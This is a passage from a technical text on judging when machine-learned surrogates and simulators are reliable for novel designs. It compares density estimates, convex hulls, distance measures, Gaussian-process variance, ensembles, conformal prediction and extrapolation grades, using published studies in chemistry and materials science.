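A density estimate reflects both how many training designs lie near a point and how close they are. The most common version, kernel density estimation, places a small hill over each training design and adds the hills together. A new design's density is the height of the resulting surface at its position. The surface is higher around a cluster of training designs than around a lone outlier.

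A density estimate handles gaps in the data better than a convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the training designs. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that if the data form a circle, the hull includes the empty middle. A density estimate can exclude the middle, and can also recognise several separate regions of familiar designs.

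The density estimate can reveal a gap in the data only if the hills have a suitable width. In the vibration example, the density at 10.5 is zero if the hills reach 2 units from each test, but the gap disappears if they reach 10 units. Schultz and colleagues set the width automatically from the distances between neighbouring data points. This removes an arbitrary choice but doesn't guarantee that the width matches the scale on which the physics changes.

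To test their method, they also had to define "outside the domain", and they used four definitions because they found no unique one. A material could count as outside if it was chemically unlike the training data, if its own prediction was poor, if predictions for a group of similar cases were poor, or if the model's error bars for such a group were unreliable. Low density generally went with all four. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the method to search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely, and likewise found that both the predictions and their error bars got worse with distance. If error bars fail in the same places as predictions, an evaluator can't rely on wide error bars to reveal an unfamiliar design.

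### The same molecules under different methods

Sahigara and colleagues compared the methods on a neural network that uses five descriptors to predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living organisms. The network was trained on 378 compounds. One test set was a random portion of the same data, and the other came from a different source and was less similar to the training compounds. The table gives the number of compounds outside each domain. "Extra error" is the typical error on those compounds minus the typical error on compounds inside, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten.

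| Method | Outside, of 95 similar compounds | Extra error | Outside, of 108 less similar compounds | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range box | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Rotated range box | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Distance from the centre | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

Here the distance from the centre accounts for correlations, so it ranks compounds in the same order as leverage. The nearest-neighbour row uses city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences on each descriptor.

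On the similar compounds, the methods barely separated good predictions from bad ones, and two of them excluded compounds that were predicted slightly better than those they kept. All of them did better on the less similar compounds, which is the case they are meant for. The range box excluded only two compounds, both predicted very badly, while the density estimate excluded 43%, many of which the model predicted well. Some of these figures are based on only a few compounds. With a second model of the same property, compounds far from the centre had smaller errors than the rest in both test sets. Sahigara and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough in every case and recommend comparing the results of several.

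### When designs have many parameters

Five descriptors is a short list, since an aircraft wing can easily have a hundred parameters. Range checks become very strict as the list grows. Suppose that the parameters vary independently and the evaluator requires each to lie within the central 95% of its past values. With 10 parameters, a new design from the same source as the old ones passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 parameters, the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the evaluator would reject about 994 of every 1,000 such designs.

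Using the full range of past values makes the check more lenient. With 1,000 past designs, an ordinary new design falls within the range on all 100 parameters about 82% of the time. But a design with all 100 parameters close to their past maximum also passes, even though nobody is likely to have tried that combination.

Distances can also hide one important change among many harmless ones. With 100 independent parameters, each following a bell curve and scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary designs are typically about 14.1 apart, and most pairs are between 12 and 16 apart. If a designer then moves one parameter five standard deviations from its mean, the typical distance from past designs rises only to about 15.0, which is well within the ordinary variation. Leverage misses the change too, because the altered design scores about 125/*n*, compared with an average of 101/*n*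 and a threshold of 303/*n*. If the parameter is the temperature of a rubber seal, the design may fail while its distance looks normal, although a range box would have caught the change.

The convex hull of the known data is a poor test of whether a design is novel when designs have many descriptors. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the common definition that a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates otherwise. A point lies outside the hull if some weighted combination of its descriptors is more extreme than that of every training point. Adding descriptors creates more such combinations, and the amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of descriptors.

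Balestriero and colleagues tested this on images, using 10, 20 or 30 of the features that a trained image-recognition network computes. With a million training images, 90% of the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images on 10 features, 26% on 20 and 1% on 30. They argue that interpolation in this sense almost surely never happens above 100 dimensions. Networks of this kind still classify new images well. They conclude that being inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will perform, and that people are wrong to explain a model's success by its ability to interpolate.

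This is a convincing argument against using the hull as a test. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), which uses the hull to classify prediction tasks, acknowledges that the hull becomes useless when there are more dimensions than observations. But distance may still be informative. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so they were ordinary by any sensible standard, yet the hull test classified them all as extrapolations. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in a standard collection lay outside the hull, but not very far outside. When every design lies outside the hull, it is more useful to report how far outside each one is, and in which representation.

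### Whether distance predicts error

In a good representation, designs that are close together behave alike, and the model makes similar errors on them. Distance from the known data should then at least rank predictions from more to less reliable. Several recent tests support this on average.

*ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into quarters by their highest Tanimoto similarity to any molecule in the training set. It measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a toxic molecule above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over a panel of toxicity tests, accuracy rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. The increase was larger for one test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, from 0.71 to 0.96, but the pattern was weak for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. *ToxLens* recommends reading similarity alongside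 the model's uncertainty estimates, not using it as a fixed rule for individual molecules.

Elsayad and Elsayad (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization*, combined fingerprint similarity, distance to five neighbours and leverage to measure how close a molecule was to the known data for their models of drugs that block the enzyme carbonic anhydrase. The models' test error rose from the class of molecules closest to that data to the class farthest from it.

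In *QT-Net* (2026), which measures distance atom by atom, error increased with distance from the training set in every version of the model. With a training set of 160 molecules, molecules with at least three rare atoms had 1.3 to 1.4 times the error of molecules with none, and this ratio rose to between 1.8 and 1.9 with the full training set. Presumably the extra data mostly helped with the common atoms. A larger database can therefore improve a model's average score while increasing its error on unusual molecules relative to ordinary ones.

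Other results are less encouraging. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) ranked test molecules by their distance to the nearest training molecule in four representations, and described its own fingerprint as modestly useful for this purpose.

In *Odor-Sight*, Sobral, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) present a public website of the same name that predicts whether a molecule has a smell. They trained a graph neural network on 3,781 molecules and held back 420. The network represents each atom by a list of numbers and updates the list in layers, each of which adds information from one bond further away. The researchers measured the distance between atoms using the lists from the third layer. An atom's score was its average distance to the five most similar atoms in a bank of 25,000 from the training set, and a molecule's score was the highest among its atoms.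 They set the boundary of the model's domain at the score that 95% of training molecules stay below when compared only with atoms from other molecules.

Of the 420 test molecules, 380 fell inside the domain. The network misclassified 35 of those (9.2%) and 6 of the 40 outside (15.0%). The error rate was higher outside the domain, as expected, but at the overall error rate there would be about 4 errors among any 40 molecules, so 6 isn't strong evidence that predictions are less reliable there. More importantly, rejecting every molecule outside the domain would have avoided only 6 of the 41 errors.

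The distance score was more useful for ranking molecules than for setting a boundary. A randomly chosen misclassified molecule had a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one with probability 0.738. Sobral and colleagues repeated the calculation with the same molecules, predictions and scoring method, but used the representation from the network's final layer, where the network has pooled the atoms into a summary of the molecule. The probability was then 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

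Sobral and colleagues also tested six molecules structurally very different from typical odorants. Only two, glutathione and sildenafil, fell outside the domain. The cancer drug imatinib has a low fingerprint similarity to the training set, but it fell inside because its individual atoms have familiar surroundings. The researchers regard this as correct, because the domain reflects what the network has learned. However, an atom-by-atom score can fail to detect a new arrangement of familiar parts. The 420 test molecules were also a random sample of the original collection, so the test included few really new molecules.

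### New materials that are closer than they look

Measuring distance can also correct an evaluator's intuition about which designs are novel. Materials scientists often train a model on data that excludes every material containing a certain element, then test it on the excluded materials. If the model succeeds, it appears able to handle new chemistry.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that left elements, groups of elements or types of crystal symmetry out of the training data. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. Li and colleagues scored them by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On one large database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of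 the omitted elements, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%.

They then estimated how densely the training data covered the omitted materials in the model's own representation. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in well-covered regions, presumably because similar elements form similar compounds. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside these regions, and *R*² for those was close to 0. For the few oxygen compounds inside, it was above 0.9. In another well-known test, models trained on materials with up to four elements predict materials with five or more. 92% of these supposedly new materials lay in well-covered regions. Most of the 700 tests therefore measured interpolation within well-covered regions.

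Li and colleagues reduced the representation to two dimensions before estimating density, which is a possible weakness. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight popular techniques for this kind of reduction on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional versions lost this information, and the points tended to look surrounded. Li and colleagues used a different technique with a similar purpose. Their results are still credible because the resulting boundary clearly separated good predictions from bad ones, at least for groups of materials. They acknowledge that density doesn't track error perfectly for individual materials.

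They found that extra training data steadily reduced the error inside the domain, but barely reduced it or even increased it outside. When they left out hydrogen and increased the training set from about 10,000 to 1 million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. An evaluator should therefore check whether the new data lie near the design before treating a larger database as a reason for confidence.

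All three databases in the study contain quantum-mechanical calculations, so the density of data around a design relates to how closely the surrogate matches the simulator. A new alloy can lie in the middle of a million calculated materials and still be far from any alloy that anyone has made and measured. To judge how closely the simulator matches the real world, an evaluator has to calculate the design's distance from the validation experiments, which are usually far fewer than the calculations.

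### Features that no descriptor records

Magnesium turned out to be easy partly because of how the models describe elements. The graph network and the decision trees use properties such as electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons) and position in the periodic table. These properties place magnesium close to calcium, so a model can apply what it has learned about one to the other. One-hot encoding instead gives each element its own yes-or-no entry. Every element is then equally far from every other, and a model has no basis for predicting the behaviour of one it hasn't seen. A language model in the study treats elements as words in much the same way. It did well on familiar materials but did worst in most of the tests that left out an element.

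The same compound can be close to the known data under one set of descriptors and far from it under another. Irrelevant descriptors waste tests by making harmless designs look distant, but missing descriptors are more dangerous because they make unfamiliar designs look close.

Range boxes, leverage, neighbour distances and density estimates all assess a design *x* using only its list of descriptors, *φ(x)*. If a new design has the same descriptors as a tested one, both get the same score, however else they differ. Changing the threshold or distance formula cannot separate them.

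Carvone, for example, exists in two mirror-image forms, one that smells of spearmint and one that smells of caraway. A standard Morgan fingerprint doesn't distinguish them unless the user includes chirality. Without it, the two forms have a Tanimoto similarity of exactly 1, so if a chemist had measured only one, the other would be at zero distance from the known data.

The aluminium panels and steel bolts in the previous section have the same problem. If the engineers describe each assembly by its panel thickness, bolt diameter and load, an assembly in seawater is at distance zero from an identical one tested dry. The descriptors omit the water, which causes corrosion that the simulator doesn't model. This is probably common, since the people who choose the descriptors often have the same idea of what matters as the people who wrote the simulator.

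Adding a descriptor for seawater doesn't solve the problem by itself, because all the tested assemblies were dry and the new column has the same value in every row. Its spread is zero, so it can't be rescaled in the usual way, and the matrix in the leverage formula no longer has an inverse. Modellers routinely delete columns that never vary, but doing so here would remove the one descriptor that could reveal the difference. The evaluator needs a separate rule that puts a design outside the domain if it changes any feature that was constant throughout the tests.

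This limit also applies to learned representations. A neural network can combine its inputs into new features, but it can't recover information that the inputs lack, and it may discard information that didn't help it fit the training data. Descriptors taken from the design file also omit quantities that arise only during a run, such as local strain rates, and these can differ greatly between two designs with nearly identical dimensions and loads.

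## Uncertainty estimates and models of a simulator's error

Some methods estimate the error in a design's predicted performance and report it as an error bar or an interval around the prediction. An evaluator cannot work out the likely size of that error from the design's distance from the known data. If one wing lies twice as far from the tested wings as another, the error in its prediction may be ten times larger or no larger at all. Error estimates help with novel designs only if they grow when the actual error does.

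### Gaussian-process variance

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process to represent a simulator's discrepancy, and engineers also use Gaussian processes as surrogates. At every point, a Gaussian process gives both a prediction and a variance. The user first chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the outputs at two points should vary together. A common choice is

*k = A² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)*

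where *d* is the distance between the points, *A* is the typical size of the output's variation and *ℓ* is the length scale, roughly the distance over which outputs stay similar. If the measurements have noise variance *τ²*, the variance of the prediction at a new point *x* is

*s²(x) = A² − vᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹v*

where *v* lists the kernel values between *x* and each measured point, and *K* holds the values for every pair of measured points. The uncertainty starts at *A²*, and measurements near *x* reduce it.

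The measured outputs do not appear in this formula, so they can affect the variance only through the choice of *A* and *ℓ*. Once those are fixed, the variance depends only on where the engineers tested. It is therefore another form of distance measure, and it misses any feature that the descriptors leave out.

The variance also stops growing far from the data. With a single noise-free measurement at distance *d*, the error bar (one standard deviation) is 0.47*A* at half a length scale, 0.80*A* at one and 0.99*A* at two. Designs three and thirty length scales away get practically the same error bar. In the simple machine example, the fitted line is wrong by no more than about 0.1 on efforts up to 4. If an engineer therefore set *A* to 0.1, the error bar could never exceed 0.1, although the line is 1.3 too high at an effort of 10 and 4.8 too high at 20. Software usually picks the *A* and *ℓ*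 that best explain the data, which may give wider error bars, but both values still come from the tested range.

If the training data are simulator runs, more runs will shrink the variance whether or not the simulator matches reality.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that predict the same quantity. An engineer might train ten neural networks from different random starting points, or fit each one to a different random sample of the data. The data constrain all ten networks in well-tested regions, so their predictions are similar there. The predictions often diverge further from those regions. The engineer uses their standard deviation as an error bar.

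The prediction of member *i* can be written as

*fᵢ(x) = y(x) + b(x) + eᵢ(x)*

where *y* is the real value, *b* is the error that all members share and *eᵢ* is the member's own error, which averages zero across the ensemble. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's removes both *y* and *b*. The spread therefore depends only on the individual errors, and the shared error can be any size without affecting it. Adding members doesn't reduce *b* either.

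Simulators that leave out the same physics share the resulting error, so their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose ten engineers calibrate the falling-ball simulator, which leaves out air resistance, and each uses their own noisy measurements of the first second. Their values of *g* range from 7.3 to 7.5, and their simulators predict that the ball will land after 1.33 to 1.35 seconds, at about 11 m/s. The real ball lands after 1.52 seconds at 6.9 m/s, well outside the narrow spread of predictions.

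One real case involves several AI programs that use a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the three-dimensional shape it folds into. In *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?*, Makhatadze examined a variant of the protein U1A that was made only because of a miscommunication. Four of its amino acids had been replaced with ionizable ones, which can gain or lose a proton and so carry an electric charge. Measurements showed that the variant had at least twice as much helical structure as natural U1A and that its molecules formed groups of three, whereas natural U1A molecules stay single.

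Four programs (AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold) predicted backbones that differed from the natural structure by less than 1 ångström, which is shorter than a typical bond between two carbon atoms. The programs also placed two of the new ionizable amino acids deep in the protein's non-polar core, although such groups normally sit on the surface. An evaluator who used disagreement between the programs to estimate their error would have concluded that there was almost no error.

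According to Makhatadze's university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026), AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold2 learn from evolutionary data and structural databases, while OmegaFold and ESMFold rely on protein sequences. OmegaFold and ESMFold produced fewer impossible structures, but neither kind of program did well with ionizable amino acids. A likely reason is that all four learned mostly from natural proteins, whose cores rarely contain charged groups.

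RPI reports that in Makhatadze's 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, every program's confidence scores were higher than its results warranted. The announcement gives no figures for the size of the excess. A plausible explanation is that the scores and the predicted structures depend on the same set of proteins. AlphaFold2, for example, calculates its confidence with a part of the network trained to predict how well its structures match known ones. Both the structure and the score can therefore be wrong for the same unfamiliar sequences.

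Makhatadze also generated thousands of sequences, changing up to all twelve amino acids in U1A's core. Most of the predicted structures had buried ionizable groups, though the proportion depended on the program. Results for two other proteins were similar. When he started short simulations of the atoms' motion from these structures, the buried groups quickly moved to the surface. He recommends such a simulation as a final check.

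This check is useful because the simulation calculates the forces between atoms, so it is unlikely to share the programs' error. However, it covers only 50 nanoseconds of motion, which is long enough to expose an implausible structure but probably too short to find the correct one. The thousands of generated sequences are supported only by chemical principles and further simulation, whereas the accidental variant has been measured.

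### Tree-based models and the extrapolation-validation test

Many chemists use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts designs with a series of yes-or-no questions about their descriptors, such as whether a beam is longer than 5 metres. Each route through the questions ends at a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the average measured value of the training designs at that leaf. An average always lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so neither a tree nor a forest can predict a value outside the range of its training values.

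Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, show this with the simple relationship *y = x*. They trained a forest of ten trees on values of *x* from 400 to 1,000. Its predictions can only lie between 417.1 and 980.0, so at *x* = 1,400 it predicts about 980. A designer looking for a record-breaking material can't use such a model to predict the record. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, can go slightly past the training values, but their predictions also become constant beyond the last split. Yu and colleagues found that the predictions of nearest-neighbour regression level off too. They class it with the tree methods, although it fails because it averages the values of nearby training designs.

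The spread of the trees' predictions also becomes constant. Designs at 1,100 and 1,400 fall on the same side of every split and reach the same leaves, so the forest assigns them identical error bars.

To find out how well a model extrapolates, Yu and colleagues propose a test that anyone with a table of data can run:

1. Sort the training designs by one descriptor, from lowest to highest.
2. Refit the model on the lowest 80% and measure its error on the highest 20%.
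3. Repeat with the order reversed, so that the model has to predict the lowest 20%.
4. Do the same for every other descriptor, and for leverage.

A design at the extreme of one descriptor may have ordinary values for all the others, so some of these predictions involve little extrapolation. Yu and colleagues therefore also calculate an "extrapolation degree", which measures how far the test designs lie outside the range of the data used to refit the model. A low error is stronger evidence that the model extrapolates well when the extrapolation degree is high.

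Yu and colleagues applied the test to 11 types of model that predict the softening temperature of polyimides, a family of heat-resistant plastics. The data covered 1,321 measured temperatures and 29 descriptors. Three kinds of linear regression, a Gaussian process and a neural network had average errors of around 20 °C, which the researchers say is close to the experimental error. The tree-based and nearest-neighbour models had average errors of around 40 °C. For a few descriptors, the tree-based models' errors approached 60 °C, roughly the level at which the researchers think a model may do no better than predicting the average.

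The test is much better than a random split for choosing between models, but it can't check predictions beyond the existing data. In the simple machine example, with efforts spread evenly from 0.1 to 4, an evaluator would refit the straight line on efforts up to about 3.2. The line would be only 4% to 7% too high on the remaining efforts, which might seem acceptable. But at an effort of 20, the line fitted to all the data is 74% too high.

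### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to construct an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value. It works with any model. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Divide the measured designs into a training set and a calibration set. (The calibration set is used only to set the width of the interval, not to adjust a simulator's constants.)
2. Fit the model to the training set.
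3. Calculate the size of the model's error on each calibration design, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the error that matches the required confidence. With 99 calibration designs and 90% confidence, this is the 90th smallest.
5. Predict the new design's value, then add and subtract the chosen error to get the interval.

This works because, if the new design is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the other 99 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true value lies inside the interval. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or the errors don't follow a bell curve.

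Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration designs and the new design is equally probable. Designs drawn at random from one source meet this condition, but a design chosen for its novelty does not, and its error is more likely to be among the largest. If errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large for novel designs, a nominal 90% interval contains the true value for only about 59% of them.

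Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all designs. Suppose 10% of designs are unusual. A method whose intervals contain the true value for 95% of the ordinary designs and only 45% of the unusual ones still meets a 90% target overall.

Chemists often scale the interval so that it is wider for predictions that seem less certain. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, did this with random forests. They divided each calibration error by *e^σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions for that molecule. After choosing a scaled error *α* from the sorted list, they calculated the interval for a new molecule as

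*prediction ± α e^σ*

using the new molecule's own *σ*. They repeated the procedure with 20 random divisions of the data and took the median of the upper limits and the median of the lower limits.

The scaling depends on the forest, whose trees can't split on a molecular fragment that no training molecule contains. Adding such a fragment to a molecule therefore leaves the prediction, the spread and the interval unchanged, even though it lowers the molecule's Tanimoto similarity to the training set. A separate similarity check can supply information that the interval lacks.

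### Testing uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar molecules

Hosni and colleagues, from the University of Sheffield and the agrochemical company Syngenta, tested whether a similarity check could identify molecules whose uncertainty estimates, given as intervals or probabilities, are less reliable. This is different from identifying molecules with less accurate predictions, because intervals can remain reliable if they widen as predictions get worse.

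For numerical properties they used 68% conformal intervals. For yes-or-no properties they used Venn-ABERS, which converts a classifier's raw score into a probability. It adds the new molecule to the calibration set twice, labelled once as inactive and once as active. Each time, it fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. This gives a lower probability *p₀* and an upper probability *p₁* that the molecule is active, and the combined estimate is

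*p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)*

For example, combining 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.64. Hosni and colleagues calculated the two probabilities with five different splits of the data and merged the results.

Their similarity check uses fingerprints and no measured properties. It calculates a molecule's average Tanimoto distance (1 minus the similarity) to its three nearest training molecules, and compares it with the same average for the training molecules. A molecule is outside the domain if its average is more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the training mean. If the averages followed a bell curve, 5% of molecules would exceed this threshold.

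They wanted test molecules that differed from the training set in the way that new projects do, so most of their test sets contain molecules that chemists measured later. For the public data on binding strength, they held out whole clusters of similar molecules. In one division of the data for the enzyme COX-2, the intervals contained 69% of the measured values on a random test set, as intended, but only 61% on a held-out group of clusters. The typical error was 26% larger on the held-out clusters, but the average interval was only 10% wider.

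The next table gives the results for the uncertainty estimates. "Less reliable outside" is the share of targets or time periods for which an uncertainty measure was worse outside the domain than inside. The last column gives the share for which the difference was also statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The table gives ranges because Hosni and colleagues used five measures of reliability and, for some data, two test sets.

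| Data | Test molecules outside the domain | Less reliable outside | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive, 12 public targets | 57–96% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| Toxic or not, 12 public tests | 2–4% | 67–100% | 0% |
| Binding strength, 21 public targets | 0–90% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Persistence in soil, 4 Syngenta time periods | 15–39% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Preference for oil over water, 4 Syngenta time periods | 15–39% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

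The clearest success came from the oil and water data, which cover about 22,000 Syngenta compounds. Inside the domain, the intervals contained more than the intended 68% of measured values in two of the four periods and very nearly 68% in a third, but they never reached 68% outside it. For binding strength, average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside about 75% of the time, but even inside, it didn't quite reach 68% for any target.

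The evidence is weaker for individual targets. The toxicity test sets had only 4 to 20 molecules outside the domain, too few to show much. For the active-or-inactive data, one measure of error in the probabilities gave the expected result for only 3 of 12 targets on the most recent molecules. Hosni and colleagues attribute results in the wrong direction to chance. Few of these were significant, but nine of twelve targets is a lot to explain that way. The study supports using similarity to warn that intervals may be too narrow, but not to calculate how much wider they should be.

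Hosni and colleagues suggest that users could base decisions only on molecules inside the domain, or treat any prediction outside it as having maximum uncertainty. They also describe earlier work in which researchers replaced the random calibration set with more recent molecules, which have to be measured first, or with molecules from different clusters. This restored some or all of the lost coverage for some datasets, because the calibration errors then included errors on less familiar molecules.

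### Indecision and novelty

Some chemists define the applicability domain by the predicted probability alone. In *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, Daood, Carey and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for proteins that pump drugs out of cells, using data on about 8,800 chemicals. They labelled predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 "out-of-domain" and excluded them when evaluating the models.

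This rule removes predictions with probabilities near 0.5, which may well improve accuracy on the rest. But a probability near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the molecule is unlike those in the training data. If chemists have tested a hundred close relatives of a molecule and half were active, 0.5 is a sensible prediction based on plenty of data.

A classifier can also be very confident about a molecule unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model has one descriptor *x* and predicts activity with probability 1/(1 + *e⁻ˣ*), and that all its training molecules lie between −3 and 3. A rule that accepts only confident predictions would reject the one at *x* = 0, in the middle of the data, where the probability is 0.5. It would accept the one at *x* = 10, far outside the data, where the probability is 0.99995. In this model, predictions become more confident as *x* moves further from the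 data in either direction. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether a molecule is novel before considering how confident the prediction is.

### Learning the domain from past errors

A model's errors can also show where to draw the boundary of its domain. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, did this for models that predict how well molecules dissolve in water. They trained a tree-based model 1,000 times on random portions of 20,229 molecules, each time predicting the solubility of the molecules left out, which gave about 100 predictions for each molecule. They scored each molecule by combining the average size of its errors with how much they varied, and labelled the worst 20% as outliers.

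They then looked for descriptors on which outliers reached more extreme values than the other molecules. For each one they set a threshold at 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles, a standard cutoff for extreme values. They ranked the resulting rules by the average score of the molecules each would exclude. The final list had 21 rules. One excludes molecules with more than six rings, and another excludes those containing a tin atom with four single bonds.

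On 1,641 separate test molecules, the typical error was 1.04 after applying the first rule, which excluded almost none of them. Applying all 21 rules excluded 10.6% and lowered the error to 0.90. Removing the same number of molecules at random did not change the error. The improvement is modest, about 13%, and some badly predicted molecules satisfied every rule. But unlike a single distance score, rules like these let a designer see which feature caused a rejection.

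An evaluator can also use past errors to choose a cut-off for distance from the training data, an approach similar to Schultz and colleagues' error-based definitions of the domain. Suppose she can tolerate errors of 5%. She holds out whole families of designs in turn, predicts their performance and groups the predictions by how much each design differs from the training data. If the typical errors, from the most similar group to the least, are 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 9% and 15%, the cut-off belongs between the fourth group and the fifth.

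Engineers can check the error bars by holding out whole families of designs, since a random selection would contain few designs that are far from the rest. If errors follow a bell curve and the error bars are correct, about 68% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation. If the share falls to 40% in some group, the error bars are too narrow there, even if the errors themselves are still tolerable.

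A cut-off chosen this way comes closer to a validated domain than one based on descriptors alone, because it reflects both observed accuracy and a stated tolerance. This holds only if the errors are calculated against physical measurements rather than a simulator's outputs.

These methods also can't learn about a kind of failure that is absent from the data. Panapitiya and Saldanha's procedure found a rule about tin because some of the badly predicted molecules contained it. If no molecule had contained tin, the tin descriptor would have been zero for every molecule, and the procedure would have discarded it at the first step. For the same reason, these methods wouldn't flag the bolted panels in seawater.

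## Checking the conditions that arise inside a simulation

Range boxes and distance measures start from a description of the design, so they miss conditions that appear only when the simulation runs. An evaluator can check for those conditions by recording the inputs to the simulator's closures and other fitted laws during the run, then comparing them with the conditions under which engineers fitted or tested each law. The simulator applies these laws at thousands or millions of separate points, and at each point a law needs only a few local inputs, such as the strain rate and temperature of one small piece of metal.

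Suppose engineers fitted a metal's strength law to tests at strain rates of up to 1,000 per second. A search algorithm then proposes a coral-shaped bracket unlike any in the database. If no part of it deforms faster than 100 per second in a simulated crash, the strength law stays within its tested range. A plain flat bracket whose dimensions match those of a dozen tested designs might still reach 20,000 per second at the edge of one small hole, far outside that range. The evaluator can check these strain rates without understanding why either bracket has the shape it has.

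Averages don't work for this check because they hide extreme conditions in small regions. If the simulation divides the bracket into a million cells, a strain rate of 20,000 per second in one cell raises the mean by only 0.02 per second. The evaluator has to look at the most extreme cells and where they are. The grid also has to be fine enough to resolve them, because a coarse cell at the edge of the hole spreads the peak over a larger area and may give a value within the validated range.

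### Grading the surroundings of each atom

Researchers have developed this check furthest for machine-learned interatomic potentials. Such a potential calculates the energy of a block of material by adding up a contribution from each atom, which depends on the positions of the neighbours within a cut-off distance. In the type studied by Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, the contribution is

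*V = θ₁B₁ + θ₂B₂ + … + θₘBₘ*

where each *B* is a fixed function of the neighbours' positions and the *θ*s are constants fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations.

To judge whether a new arrangement of atoms is familiar, they compare it with a small reference set. In the simplest version, each arrangement becomes a row of *m* numbers, one for each *B* summed over all the atoms. An algorithm called maxvol picks *m* arrangements whose rows form a square matrix *A* with the largest possible determinant, ignoring its sign. The determinant measures the volume that the rows span, so this favours arrangements that are very different from one another. For a new arrangement with row *b*, the program then calculates

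*c = bA⁻¹* and *γ = max |cₖ|*

The number *γ* is the extrapolation grade. The entries of *c* are weights, and the potential's energy for the new arrangement is the weighted sum of its energies for the reference arrangements. If *γ* is 1 or less, no weight is larger than 1, and Podryabinkin and Shapeev call the prediction an interpolation. If *γ* is 3, swapping the new arrangement into the reference set would triple the volume. The grade is closely related to leverage, because the squares of the weights add up to the new arrangement's leverage relative to the reference set.

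Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate the method with a system with a single coordinate *x* between −4 and 4. Its true energy is *x*² + *x*³*e*^(−*x*²/2), and the potential is *θ₁x*² + *θ₂x*³. The reference set has two members because there are two constants to fit. Choosing the ends of the range, −4 and 4, gives the largest determinant. The table applies their formulas at four positions, two of them outside the range.

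| Position *x* | Grade | True energy | Predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0.13 | 4.15 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16.02 | 16.02 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 25.00 | 25.04 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 64.00 | 64.17 |

The worst prediction in the table has the lowest grade. The potential has the wrong form in the middle of the range, and the grade doesn't reflect this because its formula contains no energies. At 8 the prediction is nearly right only because the true energy happens to approach *x*² at large distances. A grade above 1 therefore means that the potential is extrapolating, but the error may not be large.

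Fitting to the two ends still has an advantage, because an ordinary fit to the positions that the system visits most often puts a false energy barrier near *x* = −3. Once a simulation crosses that barrier, the system runs away towards minus infinity. The ordinary fit does have a smaller typical error, 0.25 compared with 0.46.

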